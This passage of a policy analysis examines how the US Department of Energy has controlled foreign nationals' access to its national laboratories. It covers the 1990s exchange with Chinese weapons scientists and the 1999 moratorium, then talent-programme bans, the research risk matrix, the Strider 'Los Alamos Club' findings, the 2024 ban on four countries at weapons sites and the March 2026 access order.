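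The organizers expected trouble from the start. They listed seven risks, including espionage, illegal technology transfer and damage to the careers of the scientists who took part. Several safeguards followed from this list:

- A group of officials from the White House, the State Department, DOE and other agencies approved each subject in advance.
- A steering committee with one member from each laboratory supervised the participants and made sure that the laboratories took the same line with China.
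- Counterintelligence officers ran background checks on the Chinese visitors, and briefed and debriefed American travellers.
- Chinese visitors stayed out of the areas where classified work took place, apart from courtesy calls on the director.
- Americans in China travelled as a group, booked their own hotels, brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if they knew Chinese.
- The US embassy in Beijing had to approve every trip.

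These controls were far better than any GAO had found in the ordinary visitor programme, where most Chinese visitors came without a check. They were practical partly because the exchange was small.

Di Capua accused the Cox committee of portraying the exchange as a "pipeline" for nuclear secrets. This overstates the passages he quoted, which warned that the visits helped China find and approach American weapons scientists, especially outside official meetings. Advance approval of topics is a good answer to the claim that secrets leaked in the discussions, but it does not address this warning. The organizers had the same worry, and one of the seven risks they identified was that the Chinese academy would use the exchange to pick out experts worth targeting.

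The rules for American travellers reduced the opportunities for such approaches in China, but nobody could stop a visitor to California from noticing which people knew what. Di Capua also wrote that the discussions never came close to anything that could help China's weapons programme, and no public evidence contradicts him.

In late 1998 the two sides planned more joint work. One project, with the institute that had carried out China's nuclear tests, was to study seismic methods for detecting such tests. Another was to try one of the demonstrated safeguards techniques at a Chinese fuel plant. In January 1999 the White House released some of the Cox committee's conclusions. In February the testing institute told the Americans that the work would have to wait for a better time, and the host of the 1998 demonstration postponed a visit by DOE officials. Sha Zhukang, China's chief arms control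 diplomat, cancelled China's part in a meeting at Sandia, telling his hosts that a Chinese official's presence at a national laboratory would only inflame passions further.

China therefore withdrew about nine months before the moratorium took effect. The accusations had already made the exchange politically impossible for both sides, so Congress did not have to ban it.

### What the Americans learned in return

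The visits of the 1980s gave the United States much of its early knowledge of the people who ran China's weapons programme. The founders, many of whom had trained in the West, were handing over to younger scientists educated in China and the Soviet Union, whom American specialists did not know. The Americans worked out how far the programme had advanced and who mattered in it by meeting these scientists and reading the histories that China had begun to publish. Di Capua argued that the government needed this information when it was encouraging China to join the International Atomic Energy Agency and later the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits countries not to spread nuclear weapons.

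In the 1990s, American participants briefed embassy staff on what they had seen, and the embassy sent reports on the visits to many readers in Washington. Danny Stillman's account of China's early work on small warheads, which was directly relevant to the argument about theft, also came from such contacts.

It is hard to say how valuable the exchanges were to the United States. DOE and the Cox committee had disagreed about whether the Chinese scientists were informative or misleading. They could have been both, since a host can lie about a programme's goals and still reveal a good deal by showing visitors around. Di Capua wrote much more about what China learned from the exchanges than about what the United States learned, perhaps because the latter was more sensitive. But when the exchanges ended, the United States gave up a rare source of first-hand information about Chinese weapons scientists,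 just when Washington most wanted to know what they were doing.

### The evidence on costs

On May 21, 1999, before Congress had acted, Alberts, Wulf and Shine (1999) warned in *Statement on Scientific Openness and National Security* that limits on foreign visitors could impede scientific progress and so harm the national interest. The three men led the National Academies, which advise the government on science. A committee of the Academies made the full argument later that year.

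The committee noted that DOE's laboratories carried out only 1 to 2 percent of the world's research and development and needed access to the rest. Access mattered more to the weapons laboratories after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. They had to use computer models and materials science to judge whether ageing warheads would work, and much of the best research in both fields was open. They also had to recruit, and the committee thought that few leading researchers would accept a life entirely "behind the fence". About 52 percent of doctoral students in American science and engineering programmes were not US citizens, and many came from China and India, which were on the sensitive list.

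These are good reasons to expect harm, but the committee wrote before the moratorium began, so it could not have counted lost recruits or cancelled projects. Its study was also not fully independent of the Stanford critique, because Panofsky and Michael May, a former director of Livermore, worked on both.

The committee was less convincing on the risk. It inferred from the apparent absence of serious recent losses that the existing controls on foreign contacts were "generally adequate". But the committee as a whole had not seen the classified assessments, and GAO had shown two years earlier that most visitors from sensitive countries entered without a check, so the laboratories were unlikely to find many losses. The committee also wrote that it knew of no foreign-born or foreign employee who had been the source of a classified loss in recent decades. This may have been true of foreign nationals,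 but the committee overlooked Peter Lee, who was born in Taiwan.

His case does not weaken the committee's advice against directing security measures at any ethnic group. The committee pointed out that the most notorious recent American spies, such as the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, were born in the United States. Panofsky complained that the Cox Report had cast suspicion on Asian-born scientists throughout American laboratories and companies. The prosecution of Wen Ho Lee gave those scientists reason to worry about working at Los Alamos. But neither Panofsky nor the committee gave figures for resignations or job applications, so their work does not show how many Asian American scientists left or stayed away.

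Hamre's commission came closer to measuring the effect, because it visited the laboratories after the restrictions. It had 19 members from science, defence, intelligence, law enforcement and universities, and reported in May 2002. According to Hamre's article in Issues in Science and Technology, DOE's new security measures had lowered morale, most of all at the three weapons laboratories. Security officers believed scientists would not protect secrets without detailed rules, while the scientists thought the officers cared more about proving compliance than about security.

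Hamre saw this as a security problem in itself, because he regarded scientists as the first line of defence. A host who thinks the rules are pointless may be slower to report a visitor's odd question. Hamre also criticized DOE for analysing its data only after an incident. Laboratory scientists often collected routine information on visiting researchers that counterintelligence officers could have used but did not.

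Both Hamre and the National Academies wanted DOE to concentrate its protection on the sensitive work, which Hamre compared to a few "islands" in an "ocean" of unclassified science. Their advice is sensible for documents and computers, and it would have spared the purely scientific laboratories a lot of trouble. It does less to prevent elicitation, because weapons designers still have their knowledge when they leave the protected areas.

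### The rules loosen

In June 2004 the Department of Energy replaced its July 1999 visitor rules, and several memos issued since, with a single order. The order required sites to record most visits in one national database, which was meant to replace unconnected records. Specialists in security, export control and counterintelligence would review requests, giving more scrutiny to riskier combinations of country, subject, place and length of stay. The approving official had to conclude that the benefits to the government outweighed the risks.

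The order also let laboratory directors approve visitors from sensitive countries and, with the agreement of DOE's local office, pass this power to another employee. GAO had objected to the same idea in 1998. Only the secretary or an under secretary could approve visits by nationals of countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism, and only after concluding that DOE could not achieve the same purpose another way.

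If the results of an indices check would not arrive in time, an approving official could consult a counterintelligence officer instead, but not routinely. The 1999 law appeared not to allow this for the non-public parts of the weapons laboratories.

The database was useful only if staff kept it up to date. In March 2008 Gregory Friedman, DOE's inspector general, reported several lapses, which George Lobsenz described in the newsletter Defense Daily. Some officials had not confirmed that visitors had valid passports and visas. One foreign researcher had entered a laboratory twice after hours in the month after it revoked his assignment. His background check had expired four months earlier, but his badge still worked. Officials did not know about the visits until Friedman's staff told them, and could not explain where he had gone or why.

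At one laboratory, Friedman's staff examined the records of 27 foreign nationals and found that 14 no longer needed their access. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for DOE as a whole. The problem was not limited to foreign nationals. In a separate review of 199 people cleared for especially sensitive intelligence, Friedman found 17 who had left DOE or changed jobs and no longer needed the access, including one who had been gone for about six years.

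The 1999 law did not address this kind of failure, because it regulated who could enter, not when their access ended. Friedman also found that at one weapons laboratory, visitors from non-sensitive countries, whom DOE considered low-risk, could bring in their own laptops. Counterintelligence officers feared that these visitors would plug the laptops into the internal network.

DOE loosened the rules again two years later. The deputy energy secretary's March 9 memo, *Unclassified Foreign National Visits and Assignments* (Poneman, 2010), was meant to remove "unnecessary administrative burdens". Visitors from sensitive countries would no longer need a completed indices check to enter public or controlled areas if they had no access to sensitive information. DOE also stopped re-examining assignees' passports and visas every year and abolished the headquarters panel that reviewed visitors from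 state sponsors of terrorism.

Poneman could not drop the checks for controlled areas at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, because the 1999 law still required them. To make them faster, he said that an FBI agent assigned to each weapons laboratory could search the bureau's case records on the spot, and that this would satisfy the law. But the law defined a review as covering information from both the FBI and the CIA, so a search of FBI files alone would have been less thorough than the review Congress described.

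In October 2010, a new Department of Energy order made most of these changes permanent and added others. A completed check now lasted two years, so regular visitors no longer needed a new one each time, but DOE could miss anything the agencies learned in between. Laboratory directors could now delegate their approval power without first getting a plan approved by DOE's local office. The order also removed the explicit test of benefits against risks from the conditions for approval.

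### Whether the restrictions reduced the risk

The clearest gain was in background checks at the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Sandia had skipped most of them in the mid-1990s. The law made them a condition of entry, and this requirement survived the loosening of 2010. The National Academies counted 1,824 visitors from sensitive countries in 1998. If 4 percent of checks still turned up derogatory information, checking all these visitors would have produced about 70 warnings a year, compared with about 12 at the old rate. This assumes the laboratories obeyed the law, and Friedman's findings are a reason to doubt that they always did.

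These sources do not show whether the restrictions reduced the number of visitors, or for how long. None of the studies counted visitors after 1999, and the figures for 1998 differ. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board put the number of foreign visitors to the weapons laboratories that year at 7,600, with about 34 percent from sensitive countries, while the National Academies reported 6,398, with about 29 percent from sensitive countries. Hamre reported that foreign students rose from 16 to 19 percent of staff at DOE's unclassified laboratories between 1996 and 2000, but the moratorium did not apply there.

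Some of the risk probably moved abroad. In 1998, employees of the weapons laboratories made 1,814 official trips to sensitive countries, almost exactly the number of visitors the laboratories received from those countries. The moratorium did not restrict these trips, although Peter Lee had made both of the disclosures he admitted while travelling. A Chinese physicist who could no longer visit Los Alamos might still meet a colleague from the laboratory at a conference in Beijing, where the American had less protection. No published count shows how often this happened.

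The law's effect on spying is even harder to judge. No public case shows a visitor stealing secrets from a weapons laboratory before 1999, so a lack of cases afterward would not show that the law worked. DOE was also tightening its computer security and introducing polygraphs, and either change, rather than the visitor rules, could have prevented losses.

The controversy certainly reduced contact with China. This harmed arms control, and also counterintelligence, since an official visit had revealed that Wen Ho Lee knew Hu Side.

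## 2018 to 2024: attention moves from visits to recruitment of laboratory scientists

From 2018, DOE worried less about visitors stealing documents and more about scientists taking their expertise to China. Much of this movement was legal. A physicist could leave Los Alamos for a professorship in Shenzhen and use all his unclassified knowledge there. Badges and indices checks could not prevent that, so DOE wrote new rules on whom laboratory staff could work for and which unclassified subjects some foreigners could study.

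### Expertise that leaves with people

A talent programme is a government scheme to recruit scientists from abroad. China launched its best known, the Thousand Talents Program, in 2008. Each recruit received about $155,000 and a research subsidy of up to $775,000, according to *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), a report by the private intelligence firm Strider. In a draft memo, the Department of Energy (2019) described these programmes as a way to acquire American research "legally and, in some instances, illegally".

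Some recruits kept their American jobs. Paul Dabbar, DOE's under secretary for science during Donald Trump's first term, testified at the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources hearing *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025) that DOE policy had allowed laboratory researchers to work legally for China at the same time. These recruits pose a different problem from scientists who leave, because they still have access to the laboratory and also have obligations to a foreign government.

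A recruited laboratory scientist may also host foreign visitors. Strider found that talent contracts typically require recruits abroad to host and train visiting scholars and postdoctoral researchers from China. A host with such a contract has a reason not to supervise his visitors properly or report on them.

DOE was still worried about visitors. Thomas (2019) reported in *DOE Barring Researchers From Rival Nations' Talent Programs* that the laboratories under DOE's Office of Science received some 30,000 foreign visitors a year, including about 10,000 from China. Steve Binkley, the office's acting director, told an advisory committee that foreigners had done work at some DOE facilities that was "ultimately traced back to the nuclear weapons programs" of their countries. He gave no details, so it is unclear whether any of the foreigners broke a rule.

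### The ban on joining talent programmes

DOE announced its policy on talent programmes in January 2019 and issued the first order in June. The order applied to programmes run by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Dan Brouillette, the deputy energy secretary, said, "You're either going to work for us or work for them," according to AIP.

The Department of Energy's revised order, *Foreign Government Sponsored or Affiliated Activities* (2020), banned participation in talent programmes, with no exemptions. Other ties to the four countries, such as a job, a grant, paid travel or an honorary professorship, needed approval from the energy secretary or a delegate. The order defined talent programmes broadly. An honorific title could count as compensation, and the recruit's citizenship made no difference.

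The ban covered DOE employees, employees of the contractors that run the laboratories, and most other people doing research on site, paid or unpaid. Anyone found to have a forbidden tie had at most 30 days to give it up or stop the DOE work. But the order exempted outside researchers who came under a standard agreement to use equipment such as a particle accelerator. A member of the Thousand Talents Program could therefore still do experiments at a DOE laboratory under such an agreement.

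The ban deals well with double employment, but it does much less about DOE's other concern because it applies only while someone works for DOE. A scientist can resign from a laboratory and then join a talent programme.

### The risk matrix

In December 2018 DOE's deputy secretary ordered a science and technology risk matrix, a table of research topics graded by how much harm sharing them could do. Binkley promised an "almost surgical" list. By the end of 2022 the matrix covered six fields: quantum information, high-performance computing, AI, batteries, biotechnology and particle accelerators.

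The matrix was meant for research that neither classification nor export controls already protected. The Department of Energy's *Introduction to the Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2022) gives economic and international competitiveness as the main concern. This was a considerable change from the 1990s, when DOE's list of sensitive subjects mostly covered weapons. DOE now had a reason to keep a Chinese visitor away from research with no use in building a bomb, such as work on better batteries.

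Each topic is rated green, yellow or red. Green topics need no extra controls, yellow topics are on a watch list because they might become red, and red topics are restricted for nationals and institutions of the four countries of risk. In quantum computing, for example, new approaches to building a qubit (the basic unit of a quantum computer) were green, while a programmable laboratory device with 50 to 100 qubits was yellow. In AI, basic research on learning methods was green and facial recognition was yellow. A project that trained a model on restricted data was also restricted. The public tables for these fields show no red topics, presumably because DOE treats the red areas as controlled information.

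The colours can change as research advances, and DOE wanted laboratory staff to use the matrix to notice when a project was moving from green to yellow. This is harder than checking a visitor at the gate, because a student may arrive to work on a harmless idea and still be there when it becomes valuable. Like the old subject list, the matrix works only if somebody recognizes what a project is about.

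### The 2021 access order

The Department of Energy (DOE) tied the matrix to its visitor rules in an order of January 15, 2021, five days before Trump left office. Nationals of the four countries needed a DOE exemption to access red topics. According to the department's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the order covered even a two-hour job interview on site. It also covered green-card holders, but not US citizens who held a second citizenship.

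DOE had already extended its visitor rules to universities. From late 2017 until December 2019, universities doing fundamental research were exempt if their foreign researchers did not enter DOE facilities. DOE then withdrew the exemption, according to Berkeley Lab's *Background and Description of the Issue*, and some DOE offices and laboratories began writing the access requirements into grants and contracts.

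In March 2022, under President Biden, DOE rewrote the order. DOE's *Limited Change to DOE O 142.3B, Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2022) compares the two versions. An "enhanced review" replaced the restriction and its exemptions. DOE's local office had to agree to pursue the request, which needed a written justification of how the visit would benefit the United States. Counterintelligence officers then vetted the visitor, and an under secretary or a delegate made the final decision.

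Senator Mike Lee, who chaired the 2025 hearing, said that Biden had "loosened those restrictions" and reopened the door to the Chinese Communist Party. The order's wording provides only limited support for this claim. DOE dropped its presumption of refusal, replaced its department-wide list of sensitive subjects with a definition, and exempted non-sensitive information that a laboratory had documented it would publish. But an exemption required the same local agreement, justification, vetting and under secretary's decision as before. The 2022 change also made one rule stricter by requiring staff to wait 60 days before they could use a counterintelligence consultation in place of an indices check for these visitors.

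Dabbar thought DOE's orders left too much to the judgement of political appointees, officials and laboratory employees. He wanted the under secretaries to approve every hire and visit from a country of risk, and to be barred from delegating the decision. That would make a senior official answerable for each approval, but with 10,000 Chinese visitors a year, the under secretaries would receive far more requests than they could examine carefully.

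### The 162 scientists

Strider published its report on Los Alamos in September 2022. Strider's researchers started from a 2017 South China Morning Post article reporting that so many former Los Alamos scientists worked in Chinese research that people called them the "Los Alamos Club". The article didn't name the members, so Strider searched public sources, many in Chinese, for people who had worked at the laboratory and later returned to China.

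Strider's 2022 report "The Los Alamos Club" found that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Of these, 98 had been postdoctoral researchers, 49 visiting scholars and 15 permanent staff. Nine in ten had therefore held temporary positions, and Strider acknowledged that these scientists did not have access to the laboratory's most sensitive research. At least 59 of the 162, including 13 of the permanent staff, joined the Thousand Talents Program or its branch for younger scientists.

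The total works out at fewer than five people a year. It comes without a count of all the Chinese scientists who worked at Los Alamos and then stayed in the United States, so a reader cannot tell whether 162 is a large share or a small one. Strider could not connect most of the 162 to weapons work. It counted at least 13 who had worked for defence organizations or taken part in research they sponsored, and at least seven with ties to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the nuclear weapons academy whose visits had worried the Cox committee. These are minimum figures because military work is the least likely to be made public.

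Strider's most serious example concerns warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding. Zhao Yusheng, a Los Alamos scientist with a high-level clearance, led a project in 2004 and 2005 on very hard materials for the noses of such weapons. Zhao had sponsored a postdoctoral researcher, He Duanwei, who worked at the laboratory from 2000 until at least 2003 and went back to China in 2006. In 2007, He Duanwei filed a Chinese defence patent for a penetrating warhead with similar technology, and he later led part of a defence project that involved a scientist from the weapons academy.

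Strider concluded that He had "likely leveraged or replicated" the Los Alamos research. That seems reasonable, but it does not show that he took anything he was not entitled to. Zhao had described the promise of these materials in a Los Alamos journal in 2004, and a postdoctoral researcher is supposed to learn from his sponsor. If knowledge did pass to China in this case, it probably did so through ordinary training, which is what made the new theory of the threat awkward for a laboratory.

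The dates also weaken the link to talent programmes. He Duanwei returned two years before the Thousand Talents Program existed. Chen Shiyi, a turbulence specialist and the report's central figure, left Los Alamos for Johns Hopkins University and returned to China in 2005. He later ran a laboratory that contributed to China's hypersonic glide vehicle and recruited other Los Alamos alumni to a university in Shenzhen. Zhao joined the Thousand Talents Program in 2016, after leaving Los Alamos for a university in Nevada. A ban on laboratory staff joining talent programmes would not have stopped any of these three.

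It might have helped in a different kind of case. Strider described a former Los Alamos researcher who received about $1.8 million from the US Army and Air Force between 2009 and 2015 for work on advanced materials, while running a 390-million-yuan Chinese military project on materials. He had a post at an American university and a Thousand Talents position in Nanjing. But he no longer worked for a laboratory, so only rules for university grants would have caught him.

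According to the report, at least ten of the visiting scholars and postdoctoral researchers came on a Chinese government scholarship that required them to return home afterwards. In 2017 someone advertised a position at a Los Alamos nanotechnology centre under a staff member's name, and the Chinese version asked for people on this scholarship, but the English version did not mention it. An indices check would probably find nothing on such visitors, so the visitor programme would learn much more by asking who was paying for their stay and on what conditions.

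Strider had a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief executive told Federal News Network that the firm collects and processes open-source data and delivers it to customers. The 2022 report stated that it did not suggest any illegal activity or blame Los Alamos, but the firm's marketing page, *Los Alamos to the PRC*, promises insights into China's "covert recruitment" and offers to show organizations how to protect themselves. Strider's commercial interest doesn't make the count wrong, and others can check it because the report names many of the people. But it is a reason to be careful with the interpretation, especially where Strider relies on Chinese laboratories' own websites to judge how important their work was.

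In October 2022, the Office of Rep. Waltz (2022) sent DOE a letter saying that all 162 scientists had returned "to support the CCP" (Chinese Communist Party). This overstated what Strider had written, which was only that they returned to support a variety of research programmes.

Strider could not show whether DOE's ban worked. Recruitment of Los Alamos alumni into the Thousand Talents Program peaked between 2013 and 2016, well before the ban. China also began removing information about the program from public sources in 2018, so a fall in the later figures could mean fewer recruits or fewer announcements.

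### Prosecuting false statements

The government had a case against one Los Alamos scientist when DOE issued its ban. In May 2019 Turab Lookman, who worked on materials, pleaded not guilty to lying about applying to and being accepted by the Thousand Talents Program. He pleaded guilty to one count in January 2020, and a judge later sentenced him to five years' probation and a $75,000 fine.

Lookman's crime was concealing his involvement with a Chinese recruitment program, which DOE had not yet banned its staff from joining when prosecutors charged him. The concealment matters for security because a laboratory can't manage a conflict of interest it doesn't know about. But prosecutors did not charge him with giving anything to China, and his conviction is not evidence that Los Alamos lost any research.

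The same distinction applies to the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. Many of its cases against academics were about undisclosed ties to China. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his part in the Thousand Talents Program. But a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, in 2021, and in January 2022 prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen of MIT, whom they had accused of hiding Chinese ties when he applied for a DOE grant. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who oversaw its national security cases, said he had not found that bias drove the prosecutions, but that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias.

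### Incomplete disclosures

DOE's ban depends on people reporting their foreign ties, and the disclosures were often incomplete. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025) examined all 89 disclosures that 16 of the 17 laboratories had made in fiscal years 2021 and 2022, and found that 49 lacked required information. Laboratories had failed nine times to submit a quarterly report, and the DOE committee responsible for reviewing the quarterly reports had never reviewed any.

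The order was also weaker for laboratory employees than for federal ones. It required federal employees, but not scientists employed by contractors, to disclose a possible tie before discussing it with the foreign institution. Laboratory staff also did not have to sign a yearly statement that they had joined no talent programme. The inspector general's investigators had found a laboratory employee who falsely answered no to questions about foreign activities from 2019 to 2021, and they questioned whether the laboratories were keeping such answers on file. A signed statement would make it easier to prosecute an employee who lied, though it would not stop one who was determined to lie.

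DOE accepted all five recommendations and said it was adding the yearly statement. It objected to the inspector general's warning that national security interests might not be protected, saying that this was too broad a conclusion to draw from a review of paperwork and that its intelligence office had learned the relevant information in other ways. The first objection is fair, since the inspection did not test whether anyone had secretly joined a programme. But DOE had been just as confident about its missing background checks in the 1980s, and both times it had little way of knowing whether its confidence was justified.

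### Costs and fairness

Rules aimed at Chinese recruitment fall mostly on scientists of Chinese origin, many of them American citizens. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 Chinese-origin scientists at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They found widespread fear and anxiety, which led scientists to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants. They also used the affiliations on published papers to show that the number returning to China had risen steadily.

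The survey covered university staff, not laboratory staff, and people who think about leaving often stay. Scientists also had other reasons to return, including the money China offered. Even so, if investigations frighten researchers into going back, they help China's talent programmes recruit.

GAO's *Research Security* (2026) examined whether DOE and four other agencies had safeguards against discrimination when they reviewed research grants for foreign influence. The audit did not cover access to the laboratories. GAO judged that DOE had fully adopted two of the five safeguards it looked for: several levels of review and a public commitment by its leaders. DOE had made partial progress on training staff and documenting procedures. It did not collect data on the race or ethnicity of the people it investigated, citing a lack of resources and the likely reaction of researchers.

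Only the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had data that GAO could analyse. NIH received 657 allegations of improper foreign influence between 2017 and 2024, 570 of them involving China. Most of the scientists involved identified as Asian. GAO found no statistically significant difference between racial groups in the share of cases that ended in a finding of a serious violation, and concluded that the data did not indicate discrimination in the outcomes.

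This is mildly reassuring about NIH. If investigators had been opening flimsy cases against Asian scientists, one would expect fewer of those cases to end in findings of serious violations. But the test does not cover scientists with similar undisclosed ties to other countries whom nobody investigated. An innocent researcher can also lose months to an inquiry that clears him. And the result for NIH does not show how DOE treats people.

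GAO recommended that all five agencies assess whether their safeguards worked. Only DOE disagreed. It replied that it had designed its process to prevent discrimination, that its civil rights office had reviewed the framework, and that it would review the safeguards again whenever it changed the process. GAO answered that without an assessment DOE could not know whether its reviews were discriminatory. GAO's argument is stronger, because reviewing written rules can't show how officials apply them. DOE could make an assessment without collecting data on race, for instance by giving reviewers the same file under different names and comparing their decisions.

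## 2024 to 2026: the ban at weapons sites and today's access rules

After DOE had focused for several years on the recruitment of its scientists, Congress returned to the issue of foreign visitors. In December 2024 it barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the nuclear weapons sites. DOE issued new access rules for all 17 laboratories in March 2026. A group of Republican senators wants to extend the ban to every laboratory, including those that do no weapons work.

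### What the access figures count

Much of the pressure came from a figure that the Senate Intelligence Committee disclosed in 2024. In fiscal 2023, about 40,000 foreign citizens received access to the laboratories' "premises, information, or technology", including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026).

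That wording covers people who used a laboratory's data or computers from abroad without entering the building. Tom Cotton, who became the committee's chairman in 2025, omitted this distinction when he told a hearing that one in five foreign scientists "in an American national lab" was Chinese or Russian. His proportion was correct, but it applies to everyone with access, including remote users. The total also covers all 17 laboratories, most of which have no weapons mission.

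Senator Joni Ernst's office produced another set of figures, for September 2021 to August 2024: 28,028 for Chinese nationals, 1,608 for Russians and 304 for Iranians. The Free Beacon described these both as trips and as people. If they are trips, a scientist who came five times would be counted five times.

The most detailed recent numbers cover Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025. Cotton and Mike Lee, the chairman of the Senate energy committee, published these numbers, taken from DOE data, in a letter dated June 23, 2026 (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026).

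| Type of access | Approximate number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1,900 | Short stays |
| Assignments | 1,300 | Long research stays |
| Employment | 2,100 | Formal jobs at the laboratories |
| Use of research facilities | More than 5,000 | Times that Chinese nationals used a facility, in person or remotely |

These figures add up to more than 10,000, but the same person can be counted more than once. A physicist who ran an experiment remotely every week would account for about 50 of the facility uses. DOE treats a job interview as a visit, so someone who interviewed and then got the job could appear in two rows in the same year.

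The letter does not break the figures down by laboratory or subject, so they cannot show how many of these people worked on anything sensitive. Cotton and Lee complained that DOE had not substantially reduced the exposure, but they gave no earlier figures counted in the same way, so the figures do not show a trend either. DOE treats green-card holders as foreign nationals. If its data follow that definition, some of the 2,100 employees are permanent residents, and the senators' bill would not apply to them.

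### The ban at weapons sites

The ban, which Congress put in its annual defence law, took effect on April 15, 2025. It covers the three weapons laboratories, the plants that make nuclear weapons, and sites that support the Navy's nuclear propulsion. Citizens and agents of the four covered nations may enter only the areas open to the public. The 1999 moratorium had covered every sensitive country but was designed to end once officials vouched for the visitor programme. The new ban covers fewer countries and has no end date.

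The energy secretary can waive it for an individual. At least 30 days before the person enters, the secretary must certify four things to Congress, which the U.S. Code's *10 U.S.C. § 6222* lists:

- Admitting the person is in the national security interests of the United States.
- The person will not learn any classified or restricted data.
- DOE has consulted other relevant agencies about reducing the risks.
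- The background review has not uncovered any previously unreported tie to a covered nation's military or intelligence organizations.

The last condition tests whether visitors are candid about their backgrounds. A graduate student who had left a year at a military institute off her CV could not meet it, but Hu Side, the Chinese bomb designer who greeted Wen Ho Lee at Los Alamos in 1994, could have, because everyone knew his profession.

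The law exempts permanent residents of the United States, international nuclear inspectors, and people taking part in nonproliferation exchanges under binding agreements. The 1990s exchange between American and Chinese weapons scientists might not have qualified, because the laboratories and China's weapons academy arranged it between themselves. The ban applies only to facilities, or parts of them, that directly support the National Nuclear Security Administration's work. Ambrose (2024), in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*, reported that Congress expected DOE to be able to partition dual-purpose buildings such as the National Ignition Facility. A Chinese astrophysicist could then, in principle, still do basic research in one part of Livermore.

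Visitors from other sensitive countries can still enter the weapons sites after a background review. The law now refers to the current sensitive countries list instead of the 1999 one, so the review requirement covers countries added since then. DOE can also narrow the requirement by removing a country from the list.

The summary of the ban in DOE's March 2026 access order does not quite match the law. It describes an "absolute prohibition" on entering any facility of a weapons laboratory. It mentions the exception for public areas but omits those for permanent residents and nonproliferation exchanges, and it reduces the four waiver conditions to one. The order does tell staff to apply the legal ban first, following separate DOE guidance, which may clear this up. But an official who relied on the order alone could turn away a green-card holder whom Congress meant to let in, or draft a waiver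 that does not meet the law's requirements.

### How the March 2026 order works

The Department of Energy approved Order 142.3C on March 31, 2026, replacing the 2021 order. It governs unclassified access at every laboratory, whether the visitor comes in person or logs in from abroad.

**What visitors must disclose.** Most visiting researchers supply a CV with no gaps in the past ten years. They must also sign a statement that it is complete, which warns of criminal penalties for lying. People with ties to a country of risk or a state sponsor of terrorism fill in a much longer questionnaire. It asks for:

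- ten years of work history, and the name and contact details of the current supervisor
- all publications with their co-authors, all patents, and the journals for which the person has reviewed papers
- the advisers for any recent doctorate
- who is paying for the person to work in the United States
- any money from a country of risk's government in the past seven years, including talent programmes
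- any service in that government's military, intelligence or security agencies
- any immediate relatives who work for it

The questionnaire covers much that an indices check would miss. For example, a visitor on a Chinese government scholarship now has to say who is paying for him. Counterintelligence officers must also consult a list of "organizations of concern" when they review a request, and the names of co-authors and advisers give them much more to check against the list. A dishonest visitor can still leave things out, but officials can revoke access if they later discover a deliberate omission.

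**When the checks must be complete.** The timing depends on the visitor's nationality and on what the visitor will see.

| Visitor | Indices check | Longest approval |
|---|---|---|
| From a country of risk or state sponsor of terrorism | Complete before access | Two years |
| From another sensitive country | Complete before access, except for some users of research facilities | Two years |
| From a non-sensitive country, entering a security area | Complete before access | Two years |
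| From a non-sensitive country, working on a sensitive subject | Complete before access, or afterwards at sites with no classified work | Two years |
| From a non-sensitive country, with neither of these | None | Four years |

The exception for research facilities covers outside users at laboratories that do not belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration.

These timings largely reverse DOE's 2010 loosening. Berkeley Lab told its staff that in late 2025 DOE moved certain approvals so that they mostly happen before access instead of after it.

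If a check is late, an approving official can ask for a counterintelligence consultation instead, but only in exceptional or urgent circumstances. The head of DOE's local office and the senior counterintelligence officer must both agree. This exception does not apply to hiring.

DOE recommends allowing 45 days for reviews, but Berkeley asks its staff to apply 60 days ahead for anyone from a sensitive country, because reviews have been taking almost that long and the lab cannot speed them up. Each visit needs a new approval, even if the same person has visited before. Berkeley suggests that managers interview job candidates by video while they wait for approval, and admits that the delays are a problem when it is competing for staff.

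**Enhanced review.** Nationals of countries of risk still need the enhanced review introduced in 2022 for topics that DOE's risk matrix marks as restricted, and its steps have changed little. The order also exempts outside users of research facilities from this review, again only at laboratories outside the National Nuclear Security Administration. Users from countries of risk still need an indices check, but a Chinese scientist could apparently work on a restricted topic at one of these facilities without an under secretary's approval. In the 2025 figures, Chinese nationals' access was most frequent at these facilities.

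**Who may host.** A foreign national must be an employee of DOE or its contractor to host a visitor. Nationals of state sponsors of terrorism can't host other foreigners at all. Nationals of countries of risk can't host anyone from a sensitive country, which Berkeley described to its staff as a significant change. Foreigners from any sensitive country need a waiver to directly supervise an American contractor employee with a security clearance.

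Paul Dabbar, DOE's former under secretary for science, had complained in 2025 that a Chinese citizen employed at a laboratory could recommend a Chinese group for a visit. The hosting rule largely deals with this, but it doesn't address American citizens with undisclosed foreign ties, and Wen Ho Lee was an American citizen.

Visitors must report a change of job within 30 days. If a laboratory learns something new and relevant about a person who has access, it must consult counterintelligence officers and decide within 30 days whether to continue, suspend or revoke that access. If it suspends access, it has another 45 days to decide. Laboratories must record the end of a person's access in the central database within 15 days after their last day.

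The last rule addresses part of a problem DOE's inspector general found in 2008, when a researcher's badge still worked a month after his assignment had ended, but entering a date in a database does not by itself deactivate a badge.

The rules also do not cover some activities outside the laboratories. The order exempts public events and unclassified activities outside the United States, and Berkeley told staff that the access programme did not affect its off-site events. The Cox committee had complained about laboratory scientists meeting foreign colleagues at a Holiday Inn in Albuquerque. A foreign visitor would not need approval under this order to attend such a meeting, though other rules, such as export controls, still apply to what a scientist may tell them.

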